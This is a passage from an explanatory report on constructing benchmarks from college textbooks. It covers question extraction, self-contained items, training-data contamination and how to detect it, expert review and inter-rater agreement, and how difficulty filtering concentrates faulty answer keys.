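After OCR, the software cut the books into chunks of 4,096 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, so a chunk is roughly 3,000 words. The model Llama 3.3 70B then searched each chunk for question-answer pairs, using two standards. The strict standard required a full worked solution in the text and a question that takes several steps of reasoning. The loose standard required only a complete question and a complete answer. The strict standard produced 25,483 pairs and the loose one 920,200, for a total of 945,683.

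A program then removed 177,790 questions whose wording was too similar to that of others, which left 767,893. Some duplicates arose because both standards can select the same question, but that explains at most 25,483 of the removals. The rest probably came from multiple editions of the same book, problems that authors borrow from each other, and exercises that differ only in their numbers.

Another model, DeepSeek-V3, then rewrote the remaining pairs, adding missing context to the questions and missing steps to the answers. Finally, Llama filtered out pairs that were still defective, such as those with contradictory reasoning, which left 728,767. (Removing copies of existing benchmark questions later cut this to about 650,000.)

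| Subject | Chunks with questions | Strict pairs | All pairs | After deduplication | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 63% | 6,376 | 560,162 | 472,740 | 444,126 |
| Medicine | 8% | 4,919 | 125,215 | 111,930 | 109,192 |
| Biology | 6% | 1,394 | 104,320 | 71,693 | 70,102 |
| Chemistry | 11% | 1,979 | 72,735 | 39,984 | 37,890 |
| Physics | 11% | 4,831 | 59,094 | 50,323 | 46,889 |
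| Computer science | 5% | 5,890 | 22,212 | 19,433 | 18,843 |
| Economics | 4% | 94 | 1,945 | 1,790 | 1,725 |
| Total | 13% | 25,483 | 945,683 | 767,893 | 728,767 |

Fan and colleagues write that in every subject except mathematics, fewer than 10% of chunks contained questions. Their counts, however, show 11% for chemistry and physics, which is still far below mathematics.

That gap is the main reason TextbookReasoning is so skewed towards mathematics, since software can extract questions only where an author has written some. The same thing can happen within a single book, where a chapter with sixty exercises would be heavily represented while a chapter with none would be left out.

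The extraction standard also changes the mix of subjects, so a builder who adopts the strict standard just to get better items may shift that mix unintentionally. Mathematics makes up 60% of the loose pairs but only 25% of the strict ones, while computer science goes from 2% to 23%. This is probably because many mathematics books print only the final answers to their exercises. The safest approach is to select from the extracted questions to match the blueprint and fill the gaps with expert-written or generated items.

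Fixed-length chunks also separate questions from their answers when books print the answers in an appendix, as many do, hundreds of pages after the exercises. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes software that handles this for TOME-Math, a training set from 2,118 mathematics textbooks. The software checks whether exercise numbers restart in each chapter, then matches exercises to answers by number. It also rejoins exercises that are split across pages.

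Most of TOME-Math's 380,292 questions come from the proofs in the books rather than the exercises. Here too, the yield depends on the style of the book. Graph theory books gave an average of 976 questions each, and analysis books 216. Some questions come from steps that a textbook's author skipped, often with a word like "clearly" or "obviously". A model writes the missing step as a separate problem and proves it. Only 19% of these candidates made it into the final set.

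### Why an item must stand alone

A benchmark gives a model only the item, not the chapter that came before it, so the stem must include everything needed to answer the question except general knowledge of the subject. This is true even in GraphRAG-Bench, where the software can search the 20 textbooks, because "Figure 3.2" could be in any of them.

Missing figures are the most obvious problem. Nobody can find the current in "the circuit shown" without seeing the circuit. For SciBench's problems with figures, Wang and colleagues used models that accept images. The worst case is a question that still reads well after the software has dropped its figure, because a reviewer may not notice the omission.

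References to other parts of the book, such as "use Theorem 4.2" or "prove the converse of Exercise 7", cause similar trouble. Fang and colleagues remove exercises that depend on a theorem the item doesn't state or on the result of another exercise. For its proof problems, *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves out exercises that mention section numbers. This rule is easy to automate, but it misses phrases like "the algorithm above".

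Some references are even harder to spot. One true-or-false item in CLR-Bench reads "In the step of preprocessing, tuple duplication is not needed at all." (A tuple is a row in a table.) The answer key is "false". "The step" seems to refer to a list the book had just given, and without that list it's unclear what the preprocessing is for. Dong and colleagues print one model's answer, which is also "false", but with the explanation that the need for duplication depends on the context and goals, which is sensible given that the item has lost its context.

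An item can also leave out an assumption. CLR-Bench has a fill-in-the-blank item about the interval "Knuth's algorithm" would start with on an array of 100 elements, and the keyed answer is 40. Donald Knuth devised many algorithms, and the item doesn't specify that this one concerns Shell sort, a method that compares elements a certain interval apart and then repeats with smaller intervals. The possible intervals are 1, 4, 13, 40, 121 and so on. The largest below 100 is 40, but a common version of the rule stops at a third of the array's length, which would give 13. A student would know which version the book uses, but the item doesn't give a model that information.

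The same item has "ž019" where an apostrophe should be. The curly apostrophe's code in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters, is 2019, so a program probably mangled the code. The damage may be in the dataset or only in the published paper. It's harmless here because any reader can guess the word, but losing a superscript would turn 10⁸ into 108 and make the answer key wrong.

Exercises with several parts need a different kind of repair, because a single right-or-wrong mark can't show that a model got two of three parts right. Wang and colleagues either kept only the first part or turned each part into its own problem. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark based on Brazilian university entrance exams, divides 395 questions into 919 sub-questions. Keeping only the first part is simple but often loses the hardest parts. Splitting the exercise keeps them, but if part (b) uses the result of part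 (a), the builder has to state that result in the new question for part (b).

Hao and colleagues sometimes combine parts on purpose. In one example, they turn a chapter on the Sharpe ratio, a measure of an investment's return relative to its risk, into a task in which the model calculates the ratio, interprets it and recommends an investment. Such a task is closer to real work, but somebody has to decide how much credit to give a correct ratio when the recommendation is bad.

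Models can repair many of these faults. Islam and colleagues use a model to look for undefined symbols and missing information, add what is needed, and later delete phrases such as "according to the chapter". But rewriting can also make an item depart from its source. TOME-Math's software rewrites many statements to make them self-contained, and review flags mark 48% of the questions as having no word-for-word support in the book. A repair can also reveal too much of the answer. Naming Shell sort and the stopping rule would fix the Knuth item, but if the stem also listed the intervals, the model being tested would only have to pick the largest number below 100.

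## Whether models have already seen the questions

A model can answer a well-made item without reasoning if the item was in its training data. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, and these probably include the exercises in popular textbooks. That would be contamination, but it matters whether the training data contained the book's explanations, an exercise alone, or an exercise with its solution.

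### The book, the exercise and the solution

A model that has read the textbook can still be tested on reasoning. Students also read the textbook before an exam, and a question about scheduling processes is written for test-takers who already know what a process is. GraphRAG-Bench even lets its software search the textbooks during the test. The exception is an item that stays very close to a sentence in the book, such as CLR-Bench's true-or-false item about "unlimited fast memory". A model could answer that item by remembering the sentence, though the item mostly tests memory anyway.

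Seeing an exercise in training without its solution does only a little harm to the benchmark, since the model still has to work out the answer. But developers often use other models to write solutions for training, as Fan and colleagues did with DeepSeek-V3 for hundreds of thousands of questions from other datasets.

If a model has seen an exercise with its solution, it can simply repeat the answer, which ruins the test. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as the capacity to reproduce previously observed text almost exactly, which typically works only while the wording stays nearly the same. This suggests testing for memorisation by altering the item slightly and seeing whether the score falls. The guide also warns against treating every correct recall as memorisation. A model may remember a formula and apply it to a new problem, as a good student would.

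Solutions to similar exercises are harder to classify. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied "semantic duplicates", training examples that are worded differently from a test item but would teach a model to solve it. They trained the open model Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the other half. It stayed flat on a related set of detective puzzles, though it was close to chance on those. Practice on similar problems also helps students, so the gain is real. But readers usually take a benchmark score as evidence of general reasoning, and the model may have improved only at one style of question.

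### Why popular textbooks are the most exposed

Answers to a widely used textbook's exercises appear in solution manuals, lecture notes and students' posts on study sites. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) ran web searches for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. For 13.8% of the questions, the results contained both the correct answer and much of the question's wording. The rates were highest in subjects such as philosophy and anatomy, which they attributed to dense online coverage in lecture notes, textbooks and practice solutions. The ranking of subjects means little, however, because each had only nine questions. A web page also isn't necessarily in any model's training data.

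*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, found questions from exam-based benchmarks online more often than questions from other benchmarks. Models also tended to score higher on the questions it found online. This could be because the models memorised them, but it could also be because people mostly copy standard questions, which are often easy.

Choosing representative books conflicts with avoiding questions that models have already seen, because the books that the most colleges assign also have the most solutions online. SciBench and *SciDA* (2025), a benchmark of numerical science problems, both drew on Peter Atkins's *Physical Chemistry*, and *SciDA* also used solution manuals for David Griffiths's physics textbooks. An obscure book would be safer but less representative of college teaching, so it is probably best to use the popular book only as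 a guide to the topics.

### SciBench's defence and its closed exams

Wang and colleagues relied on SciBench's problems being hard to find online or convert into text. This may have helped keep the problems out of the training data of 2023 models, although a model could still have been trained on the same exercise from a study site. It offers little protection now, since Fan and colleagues used software to convert 12,800 PDF books into text.

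Wang and colleagues also published the dataset, which is useful for checking results but lets anyone who collects training data download the problems as clean text with their answers, and in some cases with full solutions. The argument that the problems are hard to extract therefore can't apply to a model trained after the release.

The seven unpublished exams gave better protection against models having already seen the questions. They cover data mining, machine learning and differential equations, and have 103 problems by Wang and colleagues' count (their table adds up to 104). GPT-4, told to reason step by step, averaged 51.57% on the exams. With the same instruction and no worked examples, it scored 28.52% on the textbook problems.

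GPT-4's results are the opposite of what one would expect if it had memorised the textbook problems, but the two sets are too different for the comparison to show much. More than half of the data mining problems are multiple-choice or true-or-false, while the textbook problems require a number. Wang and colleagues also marked the exams with the instructors' rubrics, which can give partial credit. Comparing scores on a private set and a public one can reveal contamination only if the two sets match in difficulty and format.

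### What overlap checks can find

When Fan and colleagues built the training set TextbookReasoning, they faced the reverse problem of keeping benchmark questions out. For each textbook question, they computed an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and used it to find the five most similar items in 13 benchmarks, including SciBench. Llama 3.3 70B then judged whether the question was a paraphrase of any of the five. If it was, they removed the question and its answer, which eliminated 76,927 of 728,767 pairs, or 10.6%.

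| Subject | Pairs before the check | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 109,192 | 27,554 | 25.2% |
| Economics | 1,725 | 429 | 24.9% |
| Biology | 70,102 | 17,252 | 24.6% |
| Chemistry | 37,890 | 5,733 | 15.1% |
| Physics | 46,889 | 5,446 | 11.6% |
| Computer science | 18,843 | 1,101 | 5.8% |
| Mathematics | 444,126 | 19,412 | 4.4% |

Biology and medicine made up about a quarter of the pairs but 58% of the removals. One likely reason is that three of the 13 benchmarks are medical, so a medical question has more chances to match. Many questions in these subjects also ask for a single fact. Two people who ask which vitamin prevents scurvy will write nearly the same question without copying each other.

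The check shows that science benchmarks and textbooks on the web share many questions, whether through copying, common sources or coincidence. All of the removed questions came with answers, so they would have been the most harmful kind of contamination. But the figures don't show that any particular model trained on them, since other developers may have used different books or run their own checks. The same check removed 27% of Nemotron-Science, another training set, but only 6% of NaturalReasoning, so exposure depends heavily on which dataset a developer uses. The figures also don't show how much of any benchmark is exposed, because they count textbook questions, and twenty of those could match a single benchmark item.

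*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes one way to test whether a particular base model has already seen a benchmark's questions. Base models have learned to continue text but haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often wrote out other items from the same test set, word for word and with the correct answers. It reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K, 34.6% of GPQA's main set and 6.9% of MMLU. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8% of GSM8K, none of GPQA and less than 0.1% of MMLU.

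The researchers then counted every reproduced item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17% to 68.55%, moving it from first to last among four models. This correction is harsh, since ERNIE could probably have solved some of those items anyway. The method can also miss contamination, because a model may have learned an answer without being able to recite the whole item.

### Filtering by shared words

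Developers commonly try to prevent contamination by removing training text that shares a long run of words with a test item. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for runs of 13 words. Spiesberger and colleagues applied that rule to the semantic duplicates they had found in Olmo 3's training data. It caught 6.09% of the duplicates of problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and 0.10% of those from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. All the methods they tried combined caught only 10.87% and 0.57%, respectively.

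Their broad definition of a duplicate includes training examples that solve a more general version of the problem, which no word filter could be expected to catch. But textbook exercises would often get past a filter simply because books word the same problem differently, with a block on a ramp in one and a crate on an incline in another. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that fragments of solutions and discussion threads can still point to an answer after a developer has deleted the original question. Benchmark builders usually can't run these filters, because most developers keep their training data secret.

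### Changing the numbers

A builder can instead change the questions so that a memorised answer is wrong. For each of its roughly 1,000 problems, *SciDA* marks the quantities that can vary and includes a short Python program that calculates the answer from them. The software can then draw new values from a sensible range for each test run. The researchers tested models on the original numbers and on five random versions.

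| Model | Original numbers | New numbers | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 52.22% | 36.90% | 15.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.12% | 27.01% | 19.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a code tool | 49.84% | 38.26% | 11.6 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 28.54% | 12.08% | 16.5 |

These falls are weaker evidence of widespread contamination than the researchers claim, because random numbers also make the arithmetic harder. Textbook authors tend to pick values that work out neatly. When the researchers examined wrong answers from o3 and GPT-4o, at least two-thirds were calculation errors in every subject except biology. Giving Gemini a code tool to do the arithmetic cut its fall by about two-fifths. Some of the remaining fall may well be due to memorisation. Over 20% of the problems were private or original, so comparing the falls on those with the falls on published problems would help settle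 the question.

For *UGMathBench*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 5,062 undergraduate problems from their university's homework system, which varies the numbers to stop students from copying. They tested models on three versions of each problem. The best model, o1-mini, got all three right for 56.3% of the problems but averaged about 68% across versions. Xu and colleagues call the difference a "reasoning gap" and treat a gap of zero as true reasoning.

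But ordinary mistakes also produce a gap. Suppose a model has memorised nothing and has a 90% chance of solving any version of any problem. It would average 90% but get all three versions right only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), a gap of 17 points. The measure is useful for finding unreliable models, but it can't identify contaminated ones.

### Rewriting the items

Changing the numbers doesn't help with an item about why a router keeps copies of its forwarding table. Such items need new wording or a new setting. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao and Zhai, 2025) distinguishes two ways of rewriting advanced mathematics problems. The simpler way renames the symbols, while the other changes the mathematical setting but keeps the plan of the solution, so a model has to understand the plan well enough to apply it in the new setting.

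Rewording questions often lowers scores, but the size of the fall is hard to interpret. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o paraphrase 100 MMLU questions and write versions that describe the key terms indirectly. Average accuracy across six models fell by 5.1 points on the paraphrases and 7.0 points on the indirect versions. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because GPT-4o's score rose by 8.9 points on its own paraphrases, and DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% on the original questions, barely above guessing, which suggests that something went wrong in the set-up.

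Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, had a much better control. They compared results from Llama 2 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items with results from clean Llama 2 models. Rewording the items lowered the contaminated models' scores by about 19 points more than the clean models' scores. But on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, even clean models lost about 21 points because the rewording made the items harder. Without the clean models for comparison, Xiao and Cheng would have found contamination where there was none. The method also missed the models that had trained on the paraphrases.

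Xiao and Cheng then found that rewording the questions hardly changed the ranking of 47 public models (the two rankings had a correlation of 0.997). If all models have memorised about the same amount, their scores rise together and the order stays the same. So a contaminated benchmark may still be good for comparing models even when its scores are too high. But the 47 models are old, from families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5. ERNIE's drop from first to last is a newer case in which contamination did change the order.

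Builders can also alter the options. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct answer, in both MMLU and a university-entrance exam that had never been public. Models lost an average of 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU, but they also lost 50% on the private exam, so the large drop on MMLU is not strong evidence of memorisation by itself. The strongest model, o3-mini, fell from 89% to 65% on MMLU in English and from 92% to 77% on the private exam.

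Most of the drop must therefore come from the alteration, because a model can no longer recognise a right answer and has to rule out every other option. The extra drop on MMLU could be a sign of contamination, but MMLU may just be harder, since it also includes graduate and professional questions.

### Private and newly written questions

Keeping the test private prevents most leaks, but Xu and colleagues point out that developers then have to send in their models' answers for central marking, and that outsiders can't study the errors. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it.

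Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review 152 apparent failures by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on three benchmarks with questions from public sources. The physicists attributed 148 of them to the benchmark or its grading. They could check the answer keys for those benchmarks, but they had to work out the solutions themselves for CritPt, a set of advanced problems whose official answers they couldn't get.

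Newly written questions avoid the problem for a while. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, generate questions from research papers published after the models' training data ends. To show why dates matter, they tested three Qwen models on film questions written in March 2024. The model whose training data ended in June 2023 got 24% right, and the one with data up to mid-2024 got 44%. Much of that difference probably comes from knowing about newer films rather than from having seen the questions. Recent sources are also of little use for an undergraduate benchmark, since most of the material is decades old. The builder needs new questions about old material, like those professors wrote for CompMath-MCQ.

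Results on new questions also help show how much of a high score comes from memory. After corrections, Ansari and colleagues found that three leading models scored between 88% and 92% on undergraduate physics problems from public sources. GPT-5.6-Sol also scored 87.5% on 54 much more advanced CritPt problems, specially written by experts. Memorised solutions therefore probably explain little of the best models' success at undergraduate physics, though they could matter more for weaker models.

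Once questions are published, later models may be trained on them. A builder who has the resources should write two sets at the same time, with the same topics, formats and difficulty, then publish one and keep the other private. If a later model does much better on the published set than on the private one, contamination is the most likely reason.

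## Expert screening

Newly written questions are less likely to be in a model's training data, but they are more likely to contain mistakes because no class of students has tried them. Software can also introduce errors when it extracts existing exercises from a textbook. Most builders therefore ask experts to review the questions and then call the benchmark "expert-reviewed", a term that can mean several different things.

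### What experts can check

An expert can judge whether an item is relevant to its topic, clearly worded, and hard enough, and whether its keyed answer is correct and is the only defensible one. An item that passes one of these checks can easily fail another.

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, found many such items in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. One econometrics question begins "Consider again the VAR model of equation 16" but doesn't include the equation. The question is relevant to econometrics and its answer key may be right, but nobody can answer it from the text. A logic question treats (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect, though the two formulas mean the same thing. Some law questions assume US law without saying so.

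The annotators checked each question in a fixed order. They asked whether the question and options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and then whether the answer key marked that option as correct. The order matters because nobody can tell whether the key is right when the question is unclear.

Dong and colleagues say experts reviewed each CLR-Bench question for "relevance, clarity, and alignment with its respective concept". These criteria don't include whether the key is correct or whether only one answer is defensible. The experts may well have checked those too, particularly when they edited the gold rationales. But a question with a wrong key could meet all the stated criteria, and a specialist might dispute the malware question's key, which leaves out network analysis.

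Experts are probably least reliable when judging a question's difficulty, since people who know a subject well tend to forget what beginners find hard. Students' results are better evidence of difficulty.

### Answering before seeing the key

A reviewer who sees the question and the key together only has to judge whether the key is plausible. This makes the review quick but weak, and a persuasive explanation next to the key weakens it further.

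*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. The question is about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by letting a "draft" model propose words that the main model accepts or rejects. It asks what share of the proposals the main model should accept if the same model plays both roles. The answer key was "less than 1", with the explanation that the hardware does the two calculations in slightly different ways. An expert who read that explanation could easily accept it, since such rounding differences are real. But an expert who worked out the answer would get exactly 1, because the acceptance probability is the smaller of 1 and P(main) / P(draft), and here the two probabilities are equal.

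Having experts answer blind, without seeing the key, can also expose a hidden assumption. In CLR-Bench's item on Knuth's algorithm, the key is 40, but a common version of the rule gives 13. A reviewer who sees the key may recall only the version that produces 40. If a blind expert answered 13, the builder would discover that the item doesn't specify which version to use.

Blind answering takes longer, and someone has to settle each disagreement, because experts make mistakes too and a mismatch doesn't prove that the key is wrong. Blind answering is also a weaker check on true-or-false items, where an expert who is guessing will match the key half the time, whether or not the key is right.

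GPQA, a multiple-choice science test written by experts, used blind answering by two groups. Experts in the question's own field answered it to check the key, and skilled people from other fields answered it with web access to check whether it required expertise. On the extended set of 546 questions, the experts got about 65% right and the non-experts about 34%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The builders then used these answers to select a main set of 448 questions. Such hard questions are difficult to verify, because the 35% of answers that experts got wrong includes their own mistakes as well as faulty questions.

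### Measuring agreement between reviewers

If two people review the same items independently, the builder can measure how often they agree. Percent agreement is misleading when most items are good, because two careless reviewers who accept everything will agree 100% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of items on which the reviewers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them accepts an item. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose Ana and Ben review 100 items:

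| | Ben accepts | Ben rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Ana accepts | 85 | 5 |
| Ana rejects | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 items, so pₒ is 0.90. Each accepts 90% of the items, so by chance they would both accept 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1), which makes pₑ 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, much lower than the raw agreement of 90%.

Now suppose that they both accept 90 items and each rejects a different five of the other ten, so they never agree that an item is faulty. They still agree on 90% of the items, but pₑ rises to 0.905 and kappa falls to about −0.05.

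Gema and colleagues measured agreement among three annotators on five MMLU subjects with many errors. Kappa for whether an item had an error was 1.0 in formal logic, 0.95 in college chemistry, 0.71 in logical fallacies, 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. Agreement was highest in formal logic and chemistry, probably because a reviewer can often derive the answer in those subjects.

Kappa is not very informative when reviewers reject almost nothing. For *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models cope with misleading context, two annotators independently judged each of 150 items. Both accepted 149 items, and one annotator rejected the remaining item. Agreement was 99.3%, but treating the annotators as a single pair of reviewers gives a kappa of exactly 0. A benchmark builder in this position could mix in items with known faults and count how many each reviewer catches.

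Even a high kappa doesn't show that the reviewers are right. Two people who read the same wrong key and the same convincing explanation may well make the same mistake.

### How four benchmarks screened their items

Dong and colleagues recruited eight experts for CLR-Bench's 16 subjects, so it would be hard to get a second specialist's opinion on each item. In describing the review, they don't report how many people judged each item, how often those people agreed or how many items they rejected.

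Xiao and colleagues say even less about the screening of GraphRAG-Bench. They selected its 1,018 questions after "rigorous screening and refinement by several domain experts", and give no agreement figures. The two benchmarks very probably share their questions, so this could be the same screening or a later round that corrected some answer keys.

The researchers behind *Classroom Final Exam* describe their process in much more detail. They collected homework, quizzes and exams from public course pages, looking for problems that take several steps and have an answer that one can check objectively. Several instructors verified their own problems and solutions. Then 17 annotators, all with at least a master's degree, spent 945 hours screening, revising and checking the material. For each problem, they made three decisions:

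- whether it was too simple
- whether its answer was well defined
- whether the steps of its solution were correct

For problems with images, they also decided whether the image was necessary. They kept 449 problems, 305 with text only and 144 with images.

This comes to about 2.1 hours per problem kept, although some of that time went into rejected problems and into preparing the solution steps for a separate diagnosis of where models fail. None of the three decisions required an annotator to solve the problem without seeing the solution. Still, an annotator who checks every step is less likely to miss a mistake than one who glances at the final answer. Students had also worked through these problems in earlier years and had probably complained about some of the errors. But because the course pages are public, models may have trained on them.

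The scores below are from February 2026. An answer counts as right only if every quantity that the problem asks for is right.

| Model | Text only | With images | All 449 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 64.92% | 48.61% | 59.69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 58.69% | 48.61% | 55.46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 58.03% | 48.61% | 55.01% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.15% | 43.75% | 48.78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.79% | 36.81% | 47.66% |
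| Qwen3.5-397B | 48.52% | 45.14% | 47.44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.67% | 9.72% | 16.48% |

The margin of error is between four and five points, so the order of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5 means little.

The scores are also weak evidence of whether the answer keys are correct. If a model works through a long problem and arrives at the same formula as the instructor, the key is very likely right, unless the model has memorised it. The problems that no model solved might be hard or faulty. Each of the three Gemini models solved 70 of the 144 image problems. If they all failed on the same 74, a builder should recheck those first.

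*SuperGPQA* (2025) has 26,529 multiple-choice questions in 285 graduate subjects. Reviewing them at 2.1 hours each would have taken over 55,000 hours, so its builders divided the work between experts, students and models. More than 80 experts, who had PhDs or were working on them, chose the sources, preferring textbook examples with solutions. Students from leading Chinese universities turned the material into multiple-choice questions. Seven models then helped flag suspicious questions, and experts solved those again, spending over 30 minutes on each.

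The builders report that the students also chose the sources at first, which wasted a significant part of the early funding because experts found many of the resulting questions too easy or unreliable. They also report that some annotators, including experts, checked their answers against exercise websites, some of which had wrong solutions labeled as verified. So an expert who looks up the answer online isn't answering blind, even if the builder has hidden the answer key.

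The builders were most suspicious of a question when several models chose the same option and it differed from the answer key. The questions have nearly ten options on average, so two models that both guessed wrong would pick the same option only about one time in nine. A shared answer may therefore mean that the key is wrong. But the models may have learned the same bad solution from an exercise website, which the builders think happened often, so an expert has to solve the question rather than rely on the models' agreement.

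### Why keeping only hard items concentrates errors

*SuperGPQA* also removed questions that models found easy, so that the test would separate strong models better. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) went further and considered only questions that leading models failed. According to Scale Labs' leaderboard page for the benchmark, people submitted over 70,000 questions, and about 13,000 were hard enough to go on to human reviewers. After two rounds of review, 2,700 public questions remained. The organisers later removed questions that were easy to look up or had errors reported by the public, and added some replacements, which left 2,500.

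A wrong answer key makes a question look hard. Suppose a builder starts with 1,000 items, of which 5% have wrong keys, and keeps only those on which a model's answer doesn't match the key. If the model matches 80% of the right keys and 5% of the wrong ones, the builder keeps 190 of the 950 items with right keys and an average of 47.5 of the 50 with wrong keys. Wrong keys then make up 20% of the roughly 238 items left.

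In general, if *e* is the share of wrong keys at the start, *r* the share of right keys that the model matches and *w* the share of wrong keys that it matches, the share of wrong keys among the survivors is

*e*(1 − *w*) / [*e*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)].

The problem gets worse as models improve. With the same 1,000 items:

| Right keys the model matches | Right-keyed items left | Wrong-keyed items left | Share with wrong keys |
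|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 47.5 | 9% |
| 80% | 190 | 47.5 | 20% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 47.5 | 83% |

Undergraduate textbook questions are now easy for the best models, so keeping only the ones these models get wrong could leave a benchmark made up mostly of faulty questions.

Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam competed for $500,000 in prizes by finding questions that models got wrong, and an accidental mistake in the answer key could make a correct model answer count as wrong. Expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

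### Catching the errors after filtering

The most reliable way to catch wrong keys is to have experts solve the surviving items without seeing the keys. In the example above, suppose the experts' answers match 90% of the right keys and 5% of the wrong ones, and the builder keeps only the matching items. About 171 items with right keys and two or three with wrong ones remain, so the error rate falls from 20% to about 1.4%. The builder also loses 19 good items, though a second expert could recover some of them. Solving all 238 items would take about 120 hours at half an hour each.

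Dropping items that no model can solve is cheaper than expert screening. Fan and colleagues used a version of this on their training data. A small model attempted each question 16 times, a larger model marked the attempts out of 10, and questions averaging below 1 were removed as "potentially noisy". This is reasonable for training, where losing some good questions does little harm. In a benchmark, it would remove faulty questions but also the hardest valid ones, which best separate strong models. A builder who has already filtered for difficulty would also need a new set of stronger models, because the models used for that filter failed every remaining item.

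A third approach is to have experts check only the items where good models disagree with the answer key. This can be very efficient. When Ansari and colleagues had physicists review 152 apparent failures by one strong model, the physicists attributed 148 of them to the benchmark or its grading. But an audit that covers only a model's failures can hardly lower its score, because it misses cases where the model matched a wrong key.

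Gema and colleagues found that models did about as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, or even better, in MMLU's formal logic and professional law sections. They think the models may have memorised the answer keys. A builder should therefore also check a random sample of the items where models' answers matched the key.

### What audits of published benchmarks have found

| Benchmark | Items checked | How chosen | Result |
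|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (Gema and colleagues) | 5,700 | 100 at random from each subject | Errors in an estimated 6.49% of the whole test |
| Humanity's Last Exam (Zhai and colleagues) | 2,500 | All | 668 sound, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |
| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology (FutureHouse, reported by The Decoder) | Not reported | By subject | About 29% wrong or misleading |
| Three physics benchmarks (Ansari and colleagues) | 152 | One model's failures | 148 failures due to the benchmark or grading |
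| Generated questions on machine learning and finance (Islam and colleagues) | A tenth of the items | At random | Wrong keys in 3% for machine learning and none for finance |

These rates aren't directly comparable. The auditors chose their items in different ways, and some counted only wrong answer keys while others also counted unclear wording or bad explanations.

For MMLU, 14 experts found errors in more than 9% of the questions they reviewed. The estimate for the whole test is lower because the subjects differ in size but each contributed 100 questions to the review. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of its sample. Most of its questions came from a textbook, *Human Virology*, and many of the wrong answer keys were on simple questions, so Gema and colleagues suspect that the errors arose when someone converted the book into data. In college chemistry, over 20% of the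 sample had errors. Some questions ran over several lines in the source, and part of the question became option A while the real option D was lost.

After Gema and colleagues excluded the faulty chemistry questions, the scores of ten leading models of the time rose from 53–65% to 64–76%. They also argue that the errors changed the models' rankings, but this evidence is weaker because it compares ranks among at least 56 models before the correction with ranks among only ten afterwards. GPT-4's score on human sexuality supposedly fell from 91% to 43% once the faulty questions were gone. That could happen only if about 84% of the questions were faulty, far more than in any subject they reviewed, so something else must have gone wrong in one of the tests.

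Humanity's Last Exam fared worse, with only 668 items, or 27%, passing Zhai and colleagues' review unchanged. Outside experts first judged each question, answer and explanation, while models tried to solve each question eight times. Two teams of experts then independently proposed corrections to items that looked repairable, and another group of experts made the final decision.

This doesn't mean that the other 73% have wrong keys. Some of the 1,143 revised items had errors only in the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. The 689 uncertain items include many in engineering and the humanities, where the auditors often couldn't settle the answer. But the published scores make it possible to estimate how many items had a change to the question or key:

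| Model | All items, original | All items, after revision | Edited items, original | Edited items, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.42% | 48.2% | 18.99% | 48.93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.95% | 46.8% | 20.03% | 50.16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.35% | 43.3% | 14.44% | 52.48% |
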